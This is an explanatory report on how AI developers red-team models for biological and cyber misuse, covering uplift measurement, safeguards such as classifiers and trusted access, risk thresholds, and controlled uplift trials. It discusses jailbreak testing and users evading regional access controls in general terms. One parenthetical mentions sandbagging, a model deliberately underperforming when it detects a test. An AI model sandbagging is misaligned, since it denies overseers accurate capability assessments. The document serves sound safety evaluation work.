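# Testing AI models against highly capable misusers, and what restricted access costs researchers

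## Red-teaming, uplift and safeguards: the basic terms

Companies that build large AI models test how much they could help people do serious harm, above all with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and restrict the models that might. Both jobs are hard because the same request can come from very different people. Many vaccine makers grow their viruses in cells, so a vaccine researcher might ask a chatbot why a cell culture died overnight, a common question in biology laboratories. Someone hoping to grow a virus as a weapon might ask it in exactly the same words.

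Knowledge that can serve both good and bad ends is called "dual use", and it is common in biology. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

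So a developer has to find out whether its model would really help the attacker and, if it would, withhold that help without also stopping the researcher. Developers find out through red-teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary to learn what harm a system would permit or assist. They withhold the help through safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

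### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources they already have, such as internet search. Uplift matters more than whether the model gives out relevant facts, because almost any fact about biology would help an attacker a little.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}},$$

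where HAI is how well people do on a task with the model and H is how well they do without it. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well. If people without the model can't do the task at all, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag of its own: the model has made a threat out of someone who wasn't one.

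The ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without it is easy to read but can mislead. In an invented example, a model raises novices' successes from 1 per 100 attempts to 5, and experts' from 40 to 80. The ratio is 5 for novices and 2 for experts, yet experts gain 40 successes per 100 attempts and novices gain 4. Anyone using the ratio to decide which group is the greater concern also needs the raw figures.

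Estimates of uplift also depend on what "without the model" means. Anthropic describes significant uplift as capabilities that a person "could not find anywhere else". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, instead compares the model with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT. Once a rival has released an equally good model, a new model might add almost nothing to what is already available but still add a lot to the tools of 2021. Comparing with today's tools shows more accurately what one more release would change, but a fixed baseline stops companies from each excusing a dangerous model by pointing at the others.

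In the example of the dead cell culture, a model can list the usual causes, such as contamination or a wrong temperature, but every textbook has that list, so it gives roughly no uplift to anyone. Suppose instead that the person pastes in a week of laboratory notes, and the model works out from them that the incubator drifted out of range over the weekend. That is the kind of help an experienced colleague could give. The vaccine researcher probably has such a colleague and a lone attacker probably doesn't, so the same answer may be worth more to the attacker.

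Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes this its core argument: a good enough model can help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process, and a website can't. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) offers some evidence on the other side. When the company looked through participants' search histories from an early experiment, written troubleshooting advice turned out to be easier to find than it had expected. If that's right, a model's extra help comes less from having the advice than from picking out the piece that fits the case at hand.

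The experts who test Anthropic's models score them on a scale based on this distinction. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a 0 means the model gave nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it supplied insights that few experts in the world could.

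### Four things that people call red-teaming

The word "red-teaming" refers to at least four different activities, so a report that a model "passed" red-teaming means little unless the reader knows which of them took place.

The cheapest test is the knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Developers often use the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers laboratory troubleshooting and includes images. Human experts averaged about 22% on it, and Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. A benchmark shows whether a model has the relevant knowledge, and it is quick enough to repeat for every new version. By the definition above, it isn't really red-teaming because nobody plays an adversary. It also doesn't test whether anyone can use the answers.

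In specialist probing, people who know what an attacker would need work through a scenario with the model and judge its advice at each stage. This shows where the advice would work and where it would mislead a user. Vaccaro and colleagues object that many such exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools. Anthropic's scale partly addresses the second objection because its zero point represents what a textbook provides. But experts make this comparison by judgment, and no one attempts the task with only the textbook.

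An uplift trial is the only one of the four activities that directly measures whether having the model changes what people manage to do. The experimenters randomly assign people to a group with the model or a similar group without it, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. For its 2024 trial, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of the biologists and half of the students had the internet, and the rest had the internet plus GPT-4. The expert graders didn't know which answers came from whom. The gains were too small to be statistically significant, but in Anthropic's later trials, people with Claude 4 models wrote much better plans than people with the internet alone. Uplift trials are slow, and for safety the participants write plans or do harmless stand-in tasks.

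Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third arm to every trial, in which the model does the tasks alone. If it does as well alone as with a human partner, the people in the trial were only passing on its output, and a user's lack of skill offers much less protection than hoped.

Testers who try to defeat a model's safeguards look for a jailbreak, which is a way to get the public version of the model to provide what it should withhold. The result shows how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, not whether the model knows any virology. A tester can be very good at this without knowing any virology either. Anthropic had both its own staff and outsiders try this on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and it reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The strength of such a finding depends on how skilled the testers were and how much time they spent.

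### Capability tests and safeguard tests

These activities divide more simply into capability tests, which measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, and safeguard tests, which measure what a user can get from it with the safeguards on.

It's easy to confuse a model's lack of capability with the effect of its safeguards. If a tester puts a hard virology question to a public model and gets nothing useful back, the model may be unable to answer, or it may be able to answer but have refused. Both results get the same score, but only in the second case is there dangerous knowledge to guard, and safety then depends entirely on the refusal holding.

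To tell these apart, developers keep a version of the model without the refusals. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only". Refusals had dragged down scores in several kinds of biology test on Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic took a number of its results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot now and then refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, which the company judged too rare to affect its conclusions much. (A model might also underperform on purpose when it detects a test. The field calls this sandbagging, and removing refusals does nothing about it.)

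OpenAI's 2024 trial shows how the two kinds of test can become mixed. OpenAI gave the experts, but not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky biology questions directly. The experts' scores rose more than the students'. Even if that difference had been statistically significant, the trial could not have shown how much of it came from the experts' training and how much from their less restricted model.

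A developer needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards shows how much harm could result if they fail, or if a thief copies the model and removes them. But the public can't use that version, and judged by this test alone, every capable model would look unfit for release. The test with safeguards measures the version the public can use, but a good result doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

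### How the safeguards work

Trained refusal is part of the model itself. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of good and bad conduct until it tends to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge remains, as the helpful-only versions show, but the model becomes less likely to share it. The model decides whether to refuse based on little more than the conversation, so it can't treat the vaccine researcher and the attacker differently if they write the same thing.

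A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and flags those in a restricted area. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples it prepares from written rules about what to allow and block. It could therefore rewrite the rules and retrain the biology classifier some weeks after the public release of the main model, Fable 5. A classifier can err by blocking a legitimate request (a false positive) or by letting a dangerous one through (a false negative). Developers who worry more about false negatives will set the boundary wide enough to include some requests that are almost certainly innocent.

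A system can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026 with *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and said then that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. With a fallback, the user still gets a reply, but the weaker model's ability limits how much that reply can help an attacker or a researcher. As of August, Fable 5 still passed professional questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

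Account checks give the developer some knowledge of who is asking, which the conversation alone does not. The developer vets a person or organisation and then loosens the safeguards for that account. This is called trusted access. The newest Fable and Mythos, from November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The researcher with the dead cell culture might be approved for access.

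### From a test result to a release decision

Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so developers have tried to decide in advance when to apply them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two such levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (uplift) that enables them to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering for certain biological threats without human involvement. At High, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it needs safeguards even during development, and the 2025 text called for halting development until the company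 had worked out which safeguards would be adequate. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have a similar structure. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the scarce specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2, because it had few new ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. The company still restricted access to dual-use research biology, so a developer may well choose safeguards beyond those its thresholds require.

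The clearest recent example of a company applying a threshold comes from cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, because with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation led to stronger safeguards for release but didn't rule it out. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the rules themselves, so the 2025 wording shows how thresholds work but may not match the company's current rules.

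The weak point is the step from scores to verdict. Single tests often have a numerical mark. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But the thresholds themselves are written in words, so someone has to judge whether the scores and expert opinions together meet them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models' safety report, agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never said what higher number would have changed the verdict. That complaint seems fair. Even if no single number can capture whether a model can replace a rare specialist, it is reasonable to want the company to write down, before the tests begin, what result would change its verdict.

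## Which misuser the tests should represent: many novices or a few experts

The companies' thresholds cover both a person with basic training who copies a known weapon and an expert team that makes a new one. A test has to represent one or the other, because a trial with students shows little about what a team of virologists could do. Developers therefore have to choose participants based on which kind of misuser a model makes more dangerous.

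### From novices to state programmes

A novice has no training in the field. A trained individual has a relevant degree or job but works alone or with a few others. An expert team has several specialists, money and a laboratory. A state programme has all of these, plus purpose-built facilities and government protection.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, roughly estimates the resources available at each level of a similar scale. It draws on criteria from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The lowest level is one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree, a basic home set-up and between $10,000 and $1 million. The next is one to five people with relevant doctorates, the same budget and perhaps access to a university laboratory. A group with up to tens of PhDs might have $1 million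 to $100 million. World-class teams, probably backed by a state, might have billions. Spending also varies widely between states. By estimates that Righetti cites, South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme and the Soviet Union about $35 billion.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers much of this range. For the lower of its two biology thresholds, it gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. For the upper one, its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and it puts the number of scarce specialists at perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), but the July 2026 version has no separate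 biology threshold for states. It mentions "top-tier states" only in its recommendations for the point at which AI can do the work of large research teams.

OpenAI ties its High level to novices and one route to its Critical level to experts, in a framework that OpenAI (2026) still called its foundation in May, before the reports of a revision. But OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", so its novice is closer to a trained individual, as is the person in Anthropic's lower threshold. Neither company has a threshold for someone with no training. OpenAI's warnings cover a wider range of people than its thresholds. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors as possible misusers. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the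 same two groups as possible misusers of ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that OpenAI treated as High.

### Counting the novices

One argument for worrying mainly about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. The United States, with about 300 million people, would then have about 300 such people. At the same rate, the expected number among its roughly 200,000 people with doctorates in biology is only 0.2.

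What matters for a release decision is how many more attacks succeed because of the model. For any group, that is

$$\text{extra successes} = N \times m \times \Delta p,$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the group, $m$ is the share who are malicious, and $\Delta p$ is how much the model adds to a malicious person's chance of success. For novices this comes to $300\,\Delta p_{\text{novice}}$ and for experts to $0.2\,\Delta p_{\text{expert}}$. Experts therefore matter more only if the model raises their chance of success by more than 1,500 times as much as it raises a novice's.

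That requirement is hard to meet, and often impossible. If the model adds 0.01 of a percentage point to a novice's chance of success, it would have to add more than 15 points to an expert's, which could happen. But nobody's chance can rise by more than 100 points, so once novices gain about 0.07 of a point, no expert gain could be large enough. A novice gain that small would be hard to detect in a trial, because 1,500 novices would produce only one extra success on average.

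OpenAI's definition of High doesn't settle the matter either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 300 malicious people, that would mean anywhere from 0.03 to 300 extra successes. Help to experts could still be the larger danger at the low end of that range, but not at the high end.

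National security specialists seem to share some of the concern about less-skilled misusers. In a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, respondents saw AI's chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states (reported in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). However, the survey measures opinion, and this answer groups lone amateurs with governments.

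### How well the premises hold

The calculation assumes that malice is equally common at every level of expertise, which is probably wrong. People who want to kill may also never think of using a virus unless they know some biology. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was a senior biodefence researcher. Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a virus would try in a given year, compared with 0.01 per million people without a science degree. If experts are 30 times as likely to try, the 1,500 falls to 50.

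Righetti's other estimates allow a fuller calculation, with science and engineering graduates as a separate group. In each pair of figures below, the first assumes no new AI help, and the second assumes a future system that coaches people through laboratory work and planning. The last row is the product of the rows above it and leaves out a separate estimate of how often someone would stop the attempt.

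| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a year, per million able | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per year | 0.009 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.13 | 0.002 → 0.04 |

The PhDs, despite being so few, make about half of the capable attempts without AI help but only about a tenth with it. The graduates then make more than two thirds. So most of the added risk comes from the graduates, who know some science but have never done this kind of work. The companies' lower thresholds describe this group, and on these figures it is the group to recruit for a trial. The estimates of how many people would try also double for the two less trained groups, so a model might change who makes an attempt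 as well as who succeeds.

These are one author's judgements, and they are very uncertain. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack, with AI help, at 0.15% to nearly 13%. The model covers only individuals and groups of up to five, so it can't show whether a larger team would be worse.

The assumption that misusers act independently does not hold for larger teams. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees. By an estimate Righetti cites, it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Once such a group exists, the number of malicious biologists in the population matters less than the number of biologists the group can recruit.

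A state doesn't even need malicious biologists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recalls Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. Multiplying the number of biologists by one in a million would miss nearly all of them. (Novices aren't fully independent either. If one of them finds a way past a safeguard and posts it online, all 300 can use it.)

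The sum also counts attacks without weighting them by how many people they kill. An expert might make something worse than a novice could, and Anthropic's upper threshold concerns new weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or greater. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's attack did ten times the harm. The 1,500 would then fall to 150, or to 5 with Righetti's thirtyfold difference in willingness. An expert could easily gain five times as much from a model as a novice does. But once a contagious disease is spreading, it makes no difference who released it, and Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths if an outbreak takes off, whichever group caused it.

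### The case for experts

The simplest argument for tests that represent experts is that experts can complete the work. If novices still can't complete it with a model's help, their number doesn't matter. In one large laboratory trial, access to a model made no significant difference to how many novices finished.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that people put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't get from instructions. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can get further than specialists might expect. But chemistry and virology require different skills, and we can't estimate a success rate from one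 case because nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

A model can also help an expert only so much. Someone who would have succeeded anyway gets no uplift, however good the advice. The experts to worry about are those who lack something, such as a competent team without the one specialist it needs. Anthropic's upper threshold therefore describes a dangerous expert better than "someone with a doctorate" does.

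States employ such teams. The US intelligence community said in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, so some organisations may already have the intent. The usual reply is that a rich state can hire the specialists it needs or run its own AI models, and that it would fear retaliation and the spread of a disease to its own people. But a model could still fill a real gap in a poorly funded programme. A state can also do harm without deciding to attack anyone. Righetti's list of routes to harm includes the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union.

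Some people who want more tests with experts argue that experts should be able to get useful help from a model before novices can, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A developer that waits until novices succeed in a trial may therefore learn of the danger years late. By this argument, tests with experts are worth doing even if novices turn out to be the larger threat.

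So far, the thresholds have been reached in the opposite order. Mythos 5.1 reached Anthropic's lower threshold but, in the company's judgement, not the upper one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees but notes that fewer than ten experts may have supplied much of the evidence. This order doesn't refute the timing argument, because the lower threshold is about known weapons and the upper one is about new ones. Models may have helped experts with known weapons much earlier without reaching any threshold. To use experts' results as an early warning about novices, a developer would have to give both groups the same tasks.

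### The scientists in Anthropic's September report

Most of this debate relies on estimates and a few historical attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added some evidence from real use. As far as Anthropic knew, it was the first private company to publish evidence that its own platform may have been misused for biological weapons development.

The report has five case studies in biology, three on virus research and two on venoms and toxins. The users had bypassed Anthropic's regional access controls, and some had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It banned the accounts and withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

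Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and only some as notable for their dual-use potential, without saying how many. Some news coverage made this sound worse than it was, such as a report by the television station KEYT that described the 35 as efforts with potentially concerning activity.

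The help the scientists got varied widely. In one of the virus cases, the classifiers had confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

The two cases on venoms and toxins bear most directly on the choice between novices and experts. The users were specialists working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons, and the classifier let most of their work through. Anthropic explains that this was by design, because it had built the classifier to keep novices from obtaining known, potentially catastrophic weapons.

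In the report, Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated, since skilled ones can make their requests look like ordinary research. If so, a red-teamer who announces a harmful aim is imitating an unskilled attacker, and a refusal is little evidence that the model would refuse a skilled one.

Two people who read Anthropic's report before its release drew stronger conclusions than the company did. In Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, told the newspaper that the report supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to build pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat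 intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the research in one of the virus cases was meant for a weapon, although a military institution's involvement worried him.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reported more sceptical readings. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. He pointed out that the diseases already threatened public health and that the US military also funds infectious disease research. Another specialist, who asked for anonymity, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues. Koblentz said the evasion could be a sign of secrecy but thought it could equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers.

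The sceptics seem closer to the evidence. The cases show that skilled scientists at institutions that worry Anthropic want its models and sometimes get substantial help from them. They don't show that the scientists meant harm, and a search of state institutions can't reveal how many novices were trying to misuse the models at home. Outsiders also can't check the findings while the names remain secret. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced he was resigning over safety concerns two days before the report appeared. Both facts gave the company reason to want to look vigilant, though they don't make the cases less real.

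Others were more troubled by the reliance on the company's goodwill. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching and publishing the cases. But in a post that Gounder quotes, he wrote that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks of this kind. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, similarly complained to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, about counting on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

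Koblentz would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Little of that appears in a conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

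## Controlled trials of whether a model makes people more capable

Anthropic's September report shows what help some scientists got from Claude, but it can't show how they would have managed without the model. Uplift trials make that comparison by including a group that works without the model. The measured uplift has varied widely, depending on whether participants write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work.

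### How a trial works

Experimenters recruit people who resemble the misuser they are worried about, then randomly assign them either a model and the internet or the internet alone. If people could choose, the more motivated ones might pick the model, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment can still produce unequal groups, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

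Researchers also have to work to keep the graders from knowing who had a model, and to keep the other group from using AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest laboratory trial so far (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). An independent statistician assigned the participants to groups. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers with no part in the grading or analysis collected the samples, so the scientists who tested them couldn't tell whose they were. To keep the internet group from using AI, the team blocked chatbots, email, messaging apps and AI summaries in search results. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI to study. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

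Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome before the trial began, which guards against measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever came out best. Participants in every uplift trial still know whether they have a chatbot, which may bias the results by changing how hard they try.

### Early trials with written plans

In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two sets of plans didn't differ significantly in how workable they were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models available in the summer of 2023 had not measurably changed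 the risk of an attack.

A study with 15 teams has only 15 results to compare, however many people are on each team, so one very good team can hide a real effect or create a false one. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post about the study, quotes RAND's warning that the method was sensitive to who was on each team.

OpenAI's 2024 trial had more results to compare, with separate groups of 50 biologists and 50 students. Participants spent about three hours on five written tasks, and experts graded the accuracy of each answer out of 10. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but that result depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI made. It tested several measures on each task in both groups, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will appear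 significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is commonly used to account for this, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.25%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

OpenAI also questioned whether standard methods, which mainly guard against false alarms, suit this kind of test. The company argued that in a trial meant to warn of danger, missing a real effect could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

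Anthropic's trials were smaller but found larger effects. In its 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported in the models' system card that people with Opus 4, the stronger of the two models, scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. In groups this small, two or three unusually able people could account for much of a gap like that. A higher score also doesn't mean a plan would work. After a similar trial with an earlier model, Anthropic said even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

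Few other companies were publishing trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. (It evidently didn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial.)

All these trials measured written work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged in its 2025 essay *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that such tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests left out the physical obstacles that sceptics point to, and answering them would probably take trials in which people did physical work.

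### Trials in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The team recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, each had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

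Luck could easily produce a gap this large. If the model had no effect and the same four people would have finished in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the model group 26% of the time. With five people in each group, the gap would have to be at least four people, such as four successes against none, to meet the usual 5% standard.

The gap also shrank on the second attempt, by which time four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three of five for the internet group, but its counts for the two attempts add up to only two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap further.

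The team's observations were the more useful result of the pilot. An earlier version of the model, which could use speech and video, repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't do this, but reading its long answers slowed volunteers down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift trials will usually be too small for formal significance tests and should concentrate on recording where and how a model helps. They also recommended tasks that almost nobody in the internet group can finish, because a trial can't detect uplift on a task that everyone can already do.

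Hong and colleagues' trial came closer to meeting that last recommendation than they had intended. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday. All of them had four hours of chatbot training before they learned which group they were in. The 77 people in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the classifiers turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

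Neither group received any biology training beyond safety. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and they had to work out the rest. The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

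Four people with models did so, and five without.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
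| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is significant, but people with models did better on four of the five single tasks. The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without correcting for their number.

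Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps to measure partial progress. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group succeeded. These results aren't independent, since anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that the models helped people start tasks and get further before they failed. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate doesn't rule out zero uplift either.

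In the chat records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for their materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

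### What a null result leaves possible

A null result is one in which the difference isn't statistically significant. It's easy to read it as proof that the model did nothing, but the completion figures from this trial show how much it can leave open. Let $p_1$ be the completion rate with models and $p_0$ the rate with the internet alone:

$$p_1 = \frac{4}{77} = 5.2\%, \qquad p_0 = \frac{5}{76} = 6.6\%.$$

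The difference, $d = p_1 - p_0$, is −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio $p_1/p_0$ is 0.79, so people with models finished slightly less often than people without. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the figures would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the models would have looked helpful.

An interval shows how far luck could have moved the result. The first step is to find the range of true completion rates that fits each group's count. A standard formula, Wilson's method, gives 2.0% to 12.6% for the model group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group. Call the lower and upper ends of these ranges $l_1$ and $u_1$ for the model group, and $l_0$ and $u_0$ for the internet group. Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used, then combines them:

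$$\text{lower end} = d - \sqrt{(p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_0 - p_0)^2} = -1.4 - \sqrt{3.2^2 + 7.9^2} = -9.9$$

$$\text{upper end} = d + \sqrt{(u_1 - p_1)^2 + (p_0 - l_0)^2} = -1.4 + \sqrt{7.4^2 + 3.8^2} = 6.9$$

So the result fits anything from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The published interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so on these figures alone, the models might have done anything from cutting novices' chance of finishing by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

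The trial did rule out the effects people had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Both gains, about 22 and 15 points, are far above the upper end of the interval. The result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a co-author of the trial at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

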